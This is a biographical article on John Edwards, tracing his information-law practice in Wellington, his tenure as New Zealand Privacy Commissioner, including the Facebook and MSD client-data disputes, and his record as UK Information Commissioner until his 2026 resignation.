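# John Edwards: New Zealand information lawyer, Privacy Commissioner and UK Information Commissioner

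## Legal training and information law practice in Wellington

John Edwards is a lawyer from New Zealand who was the country's Privacy Commissioner from February 2014 to December 2021 and the UK's Information Commissioner from 3 January 2022 to 19 June 2026. He resigned from the UK post after an independent workplace investigation found a case to answer. The Information Commissioner's Office, which he had led, said his behaviour "fell short of the conduct expected from a public official" (ICO (2026)).

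### Data protection, freedom of information and the regulator

Data protection law, which New Zealand calls privacy law, governs how organisations may collect, use, share and keep information about identifiable people, such as a hospital's patient notes or a shop's customer list. The rules mostly set conditions for holding such information and rarely forbid it. An organisation needs a purpose for collecting the information, must keep it secure, and must generally let people see what it holds about them. New Zealand's Privacy Act 1993, which Edwards worked with as a practising lawyer, set out 12 principles of this kind.

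When the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee questioned Edwards about the UK post in 2021, its chair suggested that keeping data private and sharing it were at odds. Edwards disagreed, calling data protection laws "a how to, not a don't do" (*Pre-appointment hearing for Information Commissioner*, 2021). He argued that nobody would need these laws if nobody needed to share information, though he conceded that they sometimes introduce friction. He also traced almost all such laws to principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, issued in 1980.

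Freedom of information (FOI) is the public's legal right to ask public bodies for the information they hold. In New Zealand this right comes mainly from the Official Information Act 1982. The Act covers information such as policy papers, contracts and internal emails. A public body must release requested information unless it can give a legal reason for withholding it.

A lawyer might well practise in both freedom of information (FOI) and data protection, because the same documents can raise questions under both. If a journalist asks a ministry for its correspondence about a failed contract, the emails will contain officials' names and perhaps details of someone's illness or a disciplinary matter. Whoever answers the request has to weigh the public's interest in the contract against the privacy of the people named, often line by line. Edwards told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee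 that information released to one requester under FOI is released to the world, so officials should decide without regard to who is asking. People who want their own file from a public body generally rely on data protection law instead, so officials who handle requests need to know both laws.

Privacy and freedom of information (FOI) laws both need someone other than the body holding the information to settle disputes, and this is the main job of an independent information regulator. Ministers usually help choose the regulator but cannot direct how he or she decides a case, which matters because the complaint may be about a minister's own department. In New Zealand, the Privacy Commissioner investigates privacy complaints, runs education programmes and examines how proposed laws would affect privacy, while an Ombudsman handles FOI complaints. In the UK, one office handles both subjects, an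 arrangement that the British civic technology charity mySociety criticised in *To defend FOI rights, we need a separate FOI Commissioner* (2021).

Privacy regulators now deal with artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems on personal data and organisations use those systems to make decisions about people. Edwards told the committee in 2021 that anyone shown a targeted advertisement should be able to ask "who do you think I am?" He hoped this would be possible before AI made such decisions harder to understand.

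### Education and work inside government

Edwards went to school in New Plymouth, New Zealand. He then took a Bachelor of Laws and a master's degree in public policy at Victoria University of Wellington, according to the ICO's *New UK Information Commissioner begins term* (2022). Most of his later employers and clients were public bodies in Wellington, the capital.

Edwards described himself to the British MPs as "an old-school public lawyer". Public law governs how public bodies use their powers, and he relied on it when the committee's chair asked whether he would have ordered a raid that the sitting Information Commissioner had carried out. He called the question unfair. He said that disagreeing with a statutory officer's decision is not a ground for overturning it, and that the test is whether a reasonable decision-maker with the same information could have made it. Lawyers call this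 test *Wednesbury* unreasonableness, after a 1947 English case.

He held several salaried posts before and alongside private practice. The New Zealand Law Society's *Privacy Commissioner John Edwards reappointed* lists the Office of the Ombudsmen, the Privacy Commissioner's office, the Ministry of Health and the State Services Commission. The notice does not describe his duties, but the work of each office gives a fair idea of the training available there.

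Ombudsmen investigate complaints that public bodies have treated people unfairly, and they review refusals to release official information. In those reviews, staff read the disputed documents, test the agency's reasons for withholding them and help the Ombudsman reach a recommendation. Staff at the Privacy Commissioner's office, which Edwards would later lead, handle complaints from people who believe an organisation has misused their information or wrongly refused them access to it. Edwards had therefore seen both kinds of dispute from the reviewer's side.

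At the Ministry of Health, Edwards worked as a lawyer for a body that holds information. GRC World Forums, a company that runs events and a news site on regulation and compliance, lists him as a senior solicitor there from 1997 to 1999. A ministry's solicitors advise its officials on what the law allows, which in health includes how they handle medical records. New Zealand had a separate privacy code for health information from 1994. The State Services Commission oversaw the public service as a whole, including the appointment of departmental chief executives.

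The ICO says Edwards was also a policy adviser on FOI to the New Zealand Prime Minister and Cabinet. The International Institute of Communications' *John Edwards*, a profile from his time as Privacy Commissioner, instead says he "acted in legal roles" for the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the Inland Revenue Department. He could have done both policy and legal work for the Prime Minister's department, but neither source gives dates.

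He mentioned this experience in 2021, when an MP pressed him about a backlog of some 2,000 FOI complaints at the ICO and the incentive that delay gave departments to refuse embarrassing requests. Edwards replied that he had seen the problem in New Zealand and had written reports on some of these concerns for different governments there, though he did not name the reports.

### Private practice

For most of the period before 2014 Edwards worked for himself as a barrister and solicitor. Keall (2013), in *Edwards is new Privacy Commissioner*, a report for New Zealand's *National Business Review*, described three strands to the practice. He provided general corporate services to smaller Crown agencies, which are public bodies that may be too small to keep a full legal team of their own. He advised and trained staff across the public sector on information law. And he regularly carried out investigations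 and reviews for departments, Crown entities and ministers. (A Crown entity is a public body that is legally separate from the core government departments.)

GRC World Forums lists Edwards as legal counsel to the Families Commission, a Crown entity set up to speak for the interests of families, from 2003 to 2013. It also lists him as self-employed from 1993 to 2014, so the commission may have been a client of his practice rather than his employer.

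Edwards's Twitter profile in 2013, which Keall quoted, read "I do Information Law - a category I made up", and listed privacy, freedom of information, copyright and social media. He told the British committee that in about 2008 he launched a Facebook campaign to support a case he was running, and that he believed it was the first use of a Facebook page for legal advocacy in New Zealand. He reasoned that a lawyer who advises on such services has no credibility unless he is on them too.

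Official biographies differ on how long Edwards practised law. The ICO gives "more than 14 years" as a solicitor and barrister, a figure that includes his policy work for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner John Edwards reappointed* (2019) gives over 20 years in Wellington, and the British government's announcement, *John Edwards is confirmed as the new Information Commissioner*, gives 20.

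The sources may differ partly because they count different things. When the NZ Herald reported his appointment in 2013, it credited him with more than 20 years in "public law and policy", which could include his salaried jobs. The dates from GRC World Forums would support either figure. From 1993 to early 2014 is about 20 years, while from his departure from the Ministry of Health in 1999 to early 2014 is a little over 14. That would explain the ICO's number, but this is an inference, because the ICO does not say how it counted. On any of these counts, he had practised for well over a decade before he became a regulator.

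### District inspector

Edwards also held a formal appointment as a district inspector for mental health, which lasted 15 years according to the International Institute of Communications. The post had little to do with information law, but it gave him experience as an independent check on public power.

New Zealand's Mental Health (Compulsory Assessment and Treatment) Act 1992 allows the state to detain and treat some people with serious mental disorders without their consent. Under the Act, the Minister of Health appoints lawyers as district inspectors to protect these patients' rights. Inspectors visit hospitals and other services, make sure patients know how to challenge their compulsory status, and check that staff have followed the legal steps for detaining them. Patients who believe staff have breached their rights can complain to an inspector. The inspector investigates and, if the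 complaint has substance, reports to the official in charge of the area's mental health services and recommends how to put things right.

The inspector must be able to go onto a locked ward, listen to a person whom others may be inclined to disbelieve, read the file and tell the clinicians if they have got the law wrong. The inspector does not treat patients or represent them in court. Edwards held a second post of the same type for people with intellectual disabilities in compulsory care. Public Sector Executive, a British trade magazine, described both roles as "watchdog" appointments.

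### Blogging and the kiosk breach

By 2013 Edwards had a public profile that few government legal advisers seek. Keall called him an outspoken blogger on subjects ranging from torture in Fiji to a security failure at the Ministry of Social Development, which pays welfare benefits.

The MSD affair began in October 2012 with a tip to another blogger, Keith Ng. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits and job-search service, had put self-service kiosks in its offices for people to look for work online and send CVs. Someone had disabled the kiosks' ordinary file browser, but Ng explained in *MSD's Leaky Servers* that the "Open File" window in Microsoft Office still worked. Any visitor could use it to reach unsecured computers on the ministry's network without a password or special skill.

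Keall reported in *MSD failure goes far beyond kiosk security glitch* that Ng said he had been able to access thousands of files, including invoices, phone logs and correspondence with lawyers. The ministry closed the kiosks and opened an investigation. The next day, Evans (2012) gave the privacy regulator's first assessment in *Statement from Assistant Privacy Commissioner, Katrine Evans, about MSD security breach*. She said that most of the data known about at that point was invoices and server logs, and that her office had no evidence that anyone had got into the ministry's client databases but would be looking closely at that.

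Worse still, it emerged within three weeks that the ministry had been warned about urgent security flaws six months before it rolled out the kiosks and had failed to fix them, as RNZ's *MSD warned about privacy risks but failed to fix kiosk flaws* (2012) reported. One of the 12 principles in the Privacy Act required agencies to protect personal information with reasonable safeguards, and an agency that had ignored a specific warning would struggle to call its safeguards reasonable. Keall's profile describes Edwards as having been outspoken on the case but does not give his arguments. Edwards made much of his living by advising government bodies, which made the case a pointed choice of subject.

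### Selection as Privacy Commissioner

On 10 December 2013 the Justice Minister, Judith Collins, announced that she had chosen Edwards as Privacy Commissioner after a publicly advertised process. He would be the third person to hold the office, after Sir Bruce Slane and Marie Shroff, who was leaving after two five-year terms. Edwards broke the news himself in a tweet. He told the *National Business Review* that he would wind up his practice over the summer and start in February.

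In a statement that Keall reproduced in full, Collins called Edwards "an acknowledged privacy expert" with a practical understanding of the Act. She expected him to be "highly credible" and able to engage both the public and private sectors. She also singled out his knowledge of data matching, in which agencies compare their records, for example to find people who claim a benefit while earning a wage. Data matching is among the more contentious government uses of personal information because it can subject many people who have done nothing wrong to checks.

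Keall expected a livelier approach, judging that Edwards had so far been "a far more front-foot advocate" for privacy causes than either Slane or Shroff. The two expectations could conflict, since a commissioner who campaigns in public may find it harder to keep the trust of the agencies he has to persuade. A further complication was that from February Edwards would regulate departments and Crown entities that had paid for his advice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also relayed Shroff's parting view that the role had become increasingly demanding.

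## New Zealand Privacy Commissioner, 2014–2021

When Edwards became Privacy Commissioner in February 2014, he could investigate almost anyone but had little power to compel them. The Privacy Act 1993 applied to both public bodies and private businesses, which it called "agencies". Section 13 let the Commissioner inquire into any practice that might infringe privacy, advise ministers and speak publicly. Under sections 91 and 92, he could demand documents that an agency was refusing to show a complainant, so that he could judge whether the refusal was lawful. He could not fine an agency for breaking the Act or order it to comply.

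Codes of practice, which set privacy rules for a whole sector, were the nearest thing Edwards had to a binding order. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Annual Report 2014* (2014) gives an example from the year he arrived. A credit reporter, Veda Advantage, charged people $51.95 for urgent access to their own credit information. The office concluded that the charge was unlawful, but Veda would not give adequate assurances that it would act reasonably. The office then amended the credit reporting code, and Veda complied. Amending a code could work for a charge that affected many customers, but it did little for one person whose file an agency had mishandled.

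### From complaint to tribunal

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes a case that began with a quarrel between neighbours, one of whom worked for a government agency. Over three years, the employee opened the agency's files on the other man 73 times and added allegations of improper conduct. The other man found out and complained to Edwards's office.

To find an interference with privacy, the office had to establish both a breach and some harm. Principle 5 of the Act required reasonable safeguards against misuse. The employee needed access to the files for his job, but the agency had not trained him well enough about the consequences of browsing, and nothing suggested he knew that an audit might catch him. The neighbour had also suffered significant feelings of violation and humiliation. The office therefore concluded that the agency had interfered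 with the neighbour's privacy. In another case that year, a payment company had passed a customer's phone number to marketers. The office saw no sign of harm, so it reminded the company of its obligations and did not formally investigate.

A finding of interference was only an opinion. The agency reviewed its processes but refused to apologise to the neighbour or pay him. The office closed the file and gave the neighbour a certificate of investigation, which allowed him to take the case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, where people could seek compensation (Parliamentary Counsel Office, 2018).

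Few complaints got that far. In the year to June 2018, half of the office's investigations ended in settlement, against a target of 40%. Over 60% of the complaints in 2013/14 came from people who wanted the office to review an agency's response to a request for their own information, and the most common settlement was to release that information. Agencies apologised in 48 cases that year and paid money or its equivalent in 32, generally less than $5,000.

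A complainant who went on could bring the case alone, as 29 people did in 2017/18, or the Commissioner could refer it to the Director of Human Rights Proceedings, a separate official who considered the matter afresh and decided whether to sue. Edwards referred five cases that year. He wanted to abolish this second step, agreeing with the Law Commission, the country's law reform body, that it was "duplicative and inefficient". In the *Privacy Commissioner's Submission on the Privacy Bill*, he pointed out that his office was liable for the costs of these cases but had no control over the arguments.

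### The inquiry into client data

Edwards could also open an inquiry without receiving a complaint. In 2016 the Ministry of Social Development began changing its contracts with more than 2,300 charities and other social service providers. To receive funding, they would have to give the ministry each client's name, date of birth, gender, ethnicity, iwi (Māori tribe) and number of dependants, along with the youngest dependant's date of birth. Many already supplied totals and results, but they objected to identifying clients because their services included counselling after sexual violence and support for people with HIV.

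The ministry planned to start collecting the data in November 2016 but not to use it to identify anyone until July 2017. After that, it would fund a service only if the provider could connect it to an identifiable person. Clients could not opt out.

Edwards accepted that the government needed good information about the programmes it paid for. But in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into MSD Collection of Client-Level Data from NGOs*, he objected that officials had not properly considered less intrusive ways of getting it. He also found that the ministry had not clearly explained why it wanted the data. According to the Office's *Collection of NGO client data is excessive and disproportionate* (2017), providers reported that the ministry could not say definitively what it would do with the data, who else would see it or which future uses it would rule out.

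His most persuasive argument was that the policy could defeat itself by making the ministry's data worse. Some people would stay away from services they needed, and others would give false details. Sympathetic providers might help reluctant clients without recording them, and lose funding as a result. The people most in need could become "invisible" to policymakers. He suggested that Statistics New Zealand, the national statistics agency, could collect the information and give the ministry anonymised analysis.

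Edwards published his findings on 6 April 2017, concluding that the policy was inconsistent with the Act's principles. After seeing his draft, the ministry had already given sexual violence services at least another 12 months. On 24 May the government announced that contracts would no longer require client-level data until it had a new policy on data protection and use. Edwards called this a "pause in approach" in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner welcomes Government rethink of social service data collection* (2017). The government was free to ignore his report but gave way within seven weeks, though Edwards cannot take all the credit because providers had also been objecting.

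He examined the ministry again two years later. Scoop's *MSD systematically misused its investigatory powers* (2019) reported his office's finding that benefit fraud investigators had unjustifiably intruded on many beneficiaries' privacy, particularly when collecting information from third parties.

### The finding against Facebook

Inquiries and recommendations work best on bodies that care about their standing with the public or with ministers. From his first year, Edwards planned to adopt a clear policy on naming agencies that broke the Act. His investigations were almost always confidential, so naming an agency was a penalty in itself. In the year to June 2018 he named only one, Facebook. He later made heavy use of published reprimands in Britain.

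A man asked Facebook for personal information about himself that he believed was on other people's accounts. Facebook refused, and he complained. Edwards's office notified the company in September 2017 and demanded the disputed material to review the refusal. Facebook replied that New Zealand's Privacy Act did not apply to it.

On 28 March 2018 Edwards announced that Facebook had broken the Act. He reasoned that the company operated in New Zealand and served people there, and that section 10 expressly extended access rights to information an agency held overseas. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner Facebook must comply with NZ Privacy Act* reports that the company failed to respond properly to the man's request, accept that the Act applied, or comply with the statutory demand.

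Facebook said Edwards had made a "broad and intrusive" request for private data, as Arab News' *Facebook accused of breaking New Zealand privacy law* (2018) reported. Stephen Deadman, its global deputy chief privacy officer, then said Edwards' office had asked Facebook to search and disclose a year of records from seven people's accounts. He argued that disclosure would break Irish data protection law, which applied because Facebook Ireland provided the service in New Zealand. Even under New Zealand law, he argued, Facebook would not have to disclose the records, because doing so would violate the other users' rights. He said the man could instead ask a court to order disclosure.

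In *Facebook*, a reply on his office's website, Edwards (2018) called the suggestion that he wanted to trawl through users' accounts "mischievous, misleading, and disingenuous". He had never said that the complainant was entitled to any post. Facebook could lawfully have refused the request to protect other people's affairs, or transferred it to the users concerned. His office reviewed disputed hospital, police and security service records dozens of times a month, and he saw no reason to treat Facebook differently.

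Deadman's concern for the other users was reasonable, but it was mainly a reason not to give the complainant the material. It did not explain why an independent regulator could not check the refusal, unless Facebook was right about Irish law. Edwards had no power to settle that point himself. He had deleted his own Facebook account by the time Scoop's *Privacy Commissioner accuses Facebook of thumbing nose* described a stalemate that only the complainant could break, by going to an already overloaded Tribunal prone to long delays.

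### Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch and livestreamed some of the killing on Facebook. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later rejected calls for a delay on live broadcasts, saying it would interfere with their interactivity. On 7 April Edwards responded on Twitter, calling Facebook's leaders "morally bankrupt pathological liars who enable genocide", a reference to Myanmar, and accusing them of refusing to accept responsibility for any harm. The Washington Examiner also quoted his hashtag, "#dontgiveazuck".

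He soon deleted the tweets, citing the "toxic and misinformed traffic" they had prompted, according to The Week's *NZ privacy commissioner takes down tweet calling Facebook morally bankrupt liars* (2019). He did not withdraw the criticism, and linked to a radio interview on the same subject. IAPP's *New Zealand privacy commissioner challenges Facebook Zuckerberg claims* quoted him telling Radio New Zealand that livestreaming was "capable of causing great harm". The Associated Press' *New Zealand official calls Facebook 'morally bankrupt'* reported that he suggested New Zealand follow Australia in making laws that could jail executives over streamed violence.

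The tweets drew attention to Edwards well beyond New Zealand, but much of it focused on the insult. He was speaking only as a critic, because the Privacy Act dealt with personal information and gave him no power to regulate violent video.

### A second term and an international role

Justice Minister Andrew Little reappointed Edwards in 2019, praising his "global reputation in privacy" and calling him "a fearless advocate", the New Zealand Law Society reported.

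Edwards earned part of that reputation through the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, which brought together nearly 100 authorities and is now the Global Privacy Assembly. He chaired it from 2014 until its 2017 meeting in Hong Kong. Before he became chair, his office had proposed the resolution that first gave the conference a strategic direction.

### Algorithms and automated decisions

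New Zealand government agencies were becoming interested in predictive risk modelling, which uses past cases to estimate how likely something is to happen to a person. Edwards's office and Statistics New Zealand reviewed how agencies used it, to help them avoid badly developed models that could "compound bad outcomes", according to speech notes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2018).

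In May 2018 Edwards and the Government Chief Data Steward, the official who leads work on data across government, issued six principles for public bodies. Stats NZ and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Principles for the safe and effective use of data and analytics* (2018) asks agencies to:

- deliver a clear public benefit, after checking policies for fairness and bias and working with Māori as partners;
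- make sure data is fit for purpose, with special care when they reuse data that someone collected for another reason;
- focus on the people behind the data, since combining several anonymous datasets can identify someone;
- be transparent about what they hold and explain decisions in plain language;
- understand the limitations of their models, whose errors may fall more heavily on particular groups;
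- retain human oversight, with human judgement in significant decisions and a way for people to seek review.

The last principle is that analytical tools "should never entirely replace human oversight". It sets no minimum for what a human reviewer must do, so an official who approves every computer recommendation could appear to satisfy it. The principles were guidance, so an agency did not break the law merely by ignoring them.

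In the same month, Edwards asked Parliament for a stronger measure, a new privacy principle on automated decisions, in his submission on the Privacy Bill. He warned that many tools worked as "black boxes", and that developers' claims of trade secrecy could leave even the agencies using them with little understanding of how they worked. New Zealand's data-matching rules already gave some protection by requiring agencies to tell people about a discrepancy and let them challenge it before acting on it. But those rules did not cover private companies, and the Bill would phase them out for government.

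He pointed to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gave people rights to an explanation of the logic involved and to human intervention. He left the exact form of a New Zealand rule open but said that "people programme the algorithms and people must take responsibility for the decisions".

Parliament did not add the principle, but the government drew on the 2018 guidance for the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand, a set of commitments that public agencies could sign. Scoop listed the Defence Force and the Accident Compensation Corporation, the state accident insurer, among the signatories.

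### The Privacy Act 2020

Reform of the 1993 Act had been under discussion since 1998. The Law Commission finished a long review in 2011, and in May 2014, three months after Edwards started, the Cabinet accepted most of its recommendations. These included powers to order compliance and the release of personal information, and a duty to report serious breaches. The government did not introduce a Bill until 27 March 2018, the day before Edwards announced his finding against Facebook.

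By then Edwards thought the package was out of date. In a report that reached Parliament in February 2017, he had asked for civil penalties of up to $100,000 for individuals and $1 million for organisations, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner recommends data portability, brakes on data re-identification*. The Commissioner would apply to the High Court, which would decide whether to impose a penalty. He repeated the request in 2018 and warned that the Bill as it stood would be "a privacy law fit for 2013".

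Edwards argued for penalties on the grounds that a regulator needs graduated responses, from advice to serious punishment. The Bill's criminal offences covered only particular kinds of non-compliance and did not apply to public sector agencies. Prosecutions used a lot of resources and were hard to bring against large companies. A court-imposed penalty could fit the seriousness of a breach, and the prospect of one would give agencies a reason to cooperate earlier.

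He also wanted people to be able to move their data to a competing service and, in some circumstances, have it erased. The 1993 Act already barred agencies from keeping information longer than necessary, but he argued that this limit was losing its meaning as AI systems gave agencies a reason to keep everything. A right to erasure would shift the decision from the agency to the individual.

The Act that came into force on 1 December 2020 gave him four main things:

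- Agencies had to notify his office of any privacy breach that had caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm. They generally had to tell the people affected as well.
- He could issue compliance notices, which directed an agency to start or stop doing something.
- He could make binding directions to release personal information to the person it concerned.
- The Act expressly covered overseas businesses operating in New Zealand, even if they had no office there and charged users nothing.

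The last change addressed Facebook's main argument and closely followed a recommendation in Edwards's submission. The other three came from the Law Commission's package. Most of the additions he proposed himself failed. IT Brief's *Privacy Bill may limit breach fines to $10,000* reported that the select committee had avoided civil penalties, and the new criminal offences carried fines of up to $10,000. The Act contained no general right to data portability or erasure, and it kept the Director of Human Rights Proceedings.

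### The new powers in use

Breach notifications rose as soon as reporting became mandatory. Agencies had volunteered 113 in 2013/14 and 168 in 2017/18. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records 544 for the year to June 2021, 445 of them after the new Act took effect. Many breaches had probably gone unreported before, so the rise does not show that agencies were becoming more careless. Only a third of the notifications in the first 11 months met the threshold for serious harm, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Mandatory privacy breach reporting one year on*. More than a quarter of the serious breaches came from email mistakes. Agencies reported fewer than half of the serious breaches within the 72 hours that the office expected.

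Complaints, by contrast, fell from 725 in 2013/14 to 561 in 2020/21. They had been falling since before Edwards arrived, from a peak of 1,142 in 2011/12. By November 2025 they had risen to almost 1,600 a year (RNZ, 2025).

Edwards had the new powers for only 13 months. In December 2021, his last month, his office served a compliance notice on the New Zealand Police for keeping personal information longer than necessary, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Report for 1 October 2021 to 31 December 2021*. The office served the notice during an investigation into officers photographing members of the public. Under the 1993 Act, he could only have recommended that the police change their practice.

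In his final annual report, Edwards wrote that government, business and charities had come to "embrace and internalise privacy values" during his tenure. But his successor, Michael Webster, told Parliament in the *Privacy Commissioner's submission to the Petitions Committee* (2026) that the Act still gave many organisations too little incentive to meet "even the most basic privacy requirements". He asked again for civil penalties and a right to erasure, citing Edwards's 2018 submission.

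## Appointment to the UK office, priorities and record

On 26 August 2021, the British Culture Secretary, Oliver Dowden, named Edwards as the preferred candidate to succeed Elizabeth Denham as Information Commissioner. Edwards was partway through his second term as New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, and the UK office had the power to fine. According to the UK government's *Government announces preferred candidate for Information Commissioner* (2021), an advisory panel had helped ministers to choose. It included a civil servant from Dowden's department and an independent member approved by the Commissioner for Public Appointments. Ministers then recommended a name to the Queen, who made the appointment.

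In April, a cross-party group of MPs had objected to the job advert, which asked for commercial acumen and an understanding of the benefits of data sharing. Their letter was organised by the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign, whose director, Jim Killock, said the next commissioner was "dead on arrival". When the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee raised these concerns with Edwards on 9 September, he rejected the idea that a commercial outlook would weaken the human rights side of the job. He argued that people would not trust the digital economy without an assertive regulator to protect them.

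### What he told MPs

Edwards saw the Commissioner as sitting "squarely in the United Kingdom but apart from the Government". One MP raised a proposal to make the Commissioner an officer of Parliament, so that ministers would no longer choose their own regulator. Edwards saw advantages in this but said the decision was for policymakers. Another MP, Kevin Brennan, pointed out that the government could appoint him even if the committee objected. Edwards replied that nobody could do the job without the committee's confidence, and its chair, Julian Knight, took this as a promise to turn the post down if MPs found him unfit. LBC's *New Information Commissioner gets green light from MPs* reported that the committee approved him but criticised the government for delays that had forced Denham to extend her term.

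Brennan also asked twice about funding. The government paid directly for the ICO's FOI work, so it could weaken the regulator by underfunding it. Edwards responded both times by talking about other aspects of FOI. Funding later became a serious problem for him.

The government was also planning to change data protection law, much of which the UK had inherited from the European Union. MPs worried that the EU would respond by withdrawing its "adequacy" decision, which lets personal data flow to the UK without extra safeguards. Edwards quoted Fleetwood Mac's advice to "go your own way". He said the EU already accepted the laws of New Zealand, Israel and Canada, although they differed from its own, and that Britain was unlikely to abandon the principles they all shared. If Britain did lose adequacy, small and medium-sized firms would suffer most, because each would have to negotiate terms with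 its European partners. Edwards also thought he could do a lot without new legislation. He said that turning the regulatory "dial just a couple of points" could be worth billions of pounds to the economy.

Edwards began his five-year term on 3 January 2022, on a salary of £200,000. Parliament did not finish changing the law until it passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

### Priorities and ICO25

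Edwards started with a "listening tour" of businesses, public bodies and campaigners. In *John Edwards delivers his first speech as Information Commissioner* (2022), he said he had mostly heard anxiety about change, and he offered certainty. He was lukewarm about fines. Each took a great deal of time to put "a single stake in the ground", so he wanted to save large ones for cases that would settle a question for a whole sector.

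Edwards presented ICO25, his strategic plan, on 14 July 2022. In *John Edwards speech introducing ICO25* (2022), he said his most important objective was to protect people, especially those already vulnerable or disadvantaged. He spoke first about rape victims. Six weeks earlier, his office had told police forces to change how they handled victims' personal information, and a woman who had been through an intrusive police inquiry had written to him the same day. He also planned work on predatory phone calls, gambling advertisements and children's privacy. He said many of the people who most needed data protection law did not know they had any rights under it.

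For businesses, he promised templates, training and a fast advice service for innovators. He also wanted to look into binding rulings, in which the ICO would say in advance whether a practice was lawful, as some tax authorities do. He challenged his staff to save businesses at least £100 million over three years.

The ICO's FOI work needed the most improvement. In 2021 Brennan had asked Edwards to clear the backlog within six months, but Edwards had declined to promise that before he understood the office's resources. He now proposed to fast-track cases of clear public interest and to settle more disputes by bringing the two sides together. He told the audience that "information delayed is information denied", a phrase Brennan had used at the hearing.

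### Results against the targets

The ICO turned the plan into numerical targets. The results below come from the ICO's 2024/25 scorecard (2025), its *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026), and an account of its 2025/26 annual report in the trade publication Local Government Lawyer.

| Measure | Target | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection complaints answered within 90 days | 80% | 30.0% | 27.4% |
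| Data protection complaints answered within six months | 90% | 98.4% | 69% |
| FOI complaints decided within six months | 90% | 94.8% | 81.5% (January to March only) |
| Reports of data breaches closed or referred within 30 days | 80% | 83.7% | 58.8% (January to March only) |
| FOI tribunal cases successfully defended | 66% | 73.4% | 74.2% |

Rising demand explains much of the decline. Data protection complaints rose from about 42,300 in 2024/25 to 76,700 a year later, and the ICO's *Performance overview* records an increase in reported breaches from 12,412 to 17,431. But the 90-day figure had already fallen before the surge, from 64.8% in early 2024 to 12.3% at the end of that year, which the ICO partly blamed on its failure to fill vacancies. In April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner's Office* (2026), a minister, Ian Murray, pointed to a new complaints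 framework as the remedy. The ICO expects the framework to direct more effort to the cases involving the greatest harm.

The ICO's handling of freedom of information (FOI) complaints improved and then slipped back. It had aimed to decide 80% of complaints within six months, and did well enough to raise the target to 90%. It also became much more willing to use its formal powers. Since late 2022 it has issued 24 enforcement notices, which legally require a public body to act, and 36 practice recommendations. The ICO says it took more FOI enforcement action in three years than in all the previous history of the Freedom of Information Act.

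The government then refused the extra funding that the ICO had requested, and the settlement in practice cut its FOI casework staff by 10%. Complaints kept rising, from 6,361 in the year to April 2022, according to Big Issue North's *ICO to protect the vulnerable* (2022), to more than 10,000 in 2025/26. At the start of 2024/25 a complaint waited nine weeks for a caseworker. By March 2026 an ordinary complaint waited more than nine months, and the ICO had 3,505 active cases. Edwards's reforms had made the service faster, but not enough to absorb both the staff cut and the extra complaints.

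Edwards probably met his savings target, at least by the ICO's own estimate. Its economists estimated that some of its activities were worth up to £233 million to businesses over five years, or roughly £140 million over three. However, that estimate includes new revenue as well as savings, and his target covered only savings.

There is less evidence that he reached the people he most wanted to help. The share of the public who knew all their data protection rights rose from 14% in 2023/24 to 16% the next year, and stayed there. ICO25 listed the diversity of the people using the ICO's services as a measure of success, but in 2025 the office admitted that it did not collect data on this.

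### The public sector approach

Edwards made his most disputed decision in June 2022, two weeks before he launched ICO25, when he told public bodies in an open letter that for the next two years he would fine them only in "the most egregious cases" (ICO, 2022).

Edwards argued that a fine on a company costs its shareholders, who can press the directors to do better. A fine on a hospital or a council comes out of its budget for services, and the people who use those services may be those whose information it lost. They "get punished twice", he wrote. A fine on a government department largely moves public money from one account to another.

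Instead of large fines, he offered more reprimands, which the ICO would publish, and more enforcement notices. He would also publish the fine that each body would otherwise have paid, to show others how serious the breach was. In return, he expected senior officials to put time and money into data protection. If he did not see improvement, he would "look again".

The Cabinet Office was an early beneficiary. The law firm Excello Law's *To fine or not to fine?* reported that the ICO had fined the department £500,000 for a serious breach, but agreed in November 2022 to accept £50,000. The largest fine of the trial was the £750,000 that the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) had to pay in 2024, after a breach that led Edwards to warn public bodies against putting spreadsheets online. That fine and £350,000 from the Ministry of Defence made up nearly all of the £1.2 million that the ICO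 charged public bodies under the trial.

The ICO estimated that fines could have totalled £23.2 million without the policy. The £22 million difference reflects both reductions to the four fines and reprimands given to some bodies that might otherwise have been fined.

ICO economists who had not worked on the trial evaluated it in the ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024). They counted about 77 reprimands, 54% more than in the previous two years, and four-fifths went to public bodies. Nearly half of the data protection officers they surveyed in central government reported new or better procedures. Many found published reprimands useful for getting their bosses' attention.

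The ICO had made less effort outside Whitehall, and the results there were worse. Some data protection officers in councils and other local bodies said it had become harder to argue for resources now that a fine was unlikely. Some public bodies believed for a time that the ICO had stopped regulating them. About a third of all survey respondents thought the ICO's extra engagement had improved compliance, and about a third saw no improvement.

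The economists also found that the ICO had made limited use of enforcement notices and warnings, despite what Edwards had promised. There was little clear evidence that public bodies had invested more in data protection, which was half of his bargain, so the trial had failed his own test on that point. He nevertheless decided to continue the policy, announcing in *Statement on the public sector approach* (2024) that he would consult on which bodies it covered and when he would fine them. The ICO published clearer rules on both in 2025, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

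### The dispute over enforcement

The Open Rights Group doubted the appointment from the start and became the most persistent critic of Edwards's record. Its campaign page *Reset the ICO* says that the ICO took "regulatory action" in one case out of 25,582 complaints in 2024. That figure is hard to interpret. The ICO's own total for 2024/25 was about 42,300, so the two organisations were probably counting different things. A complaint can also end with an organisation putting something right without any formal action.

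Edwards does not seem to have responded to the count directly, but he had a general reply to such criticism. He told MPs in October 2025 that investigations were a "whack-a-mole" way to improve standards, and that he could achieve more by working on whole systems. That may be a good reason to investigate fewer cases, but it does little to help people whose own complaints produced no result.

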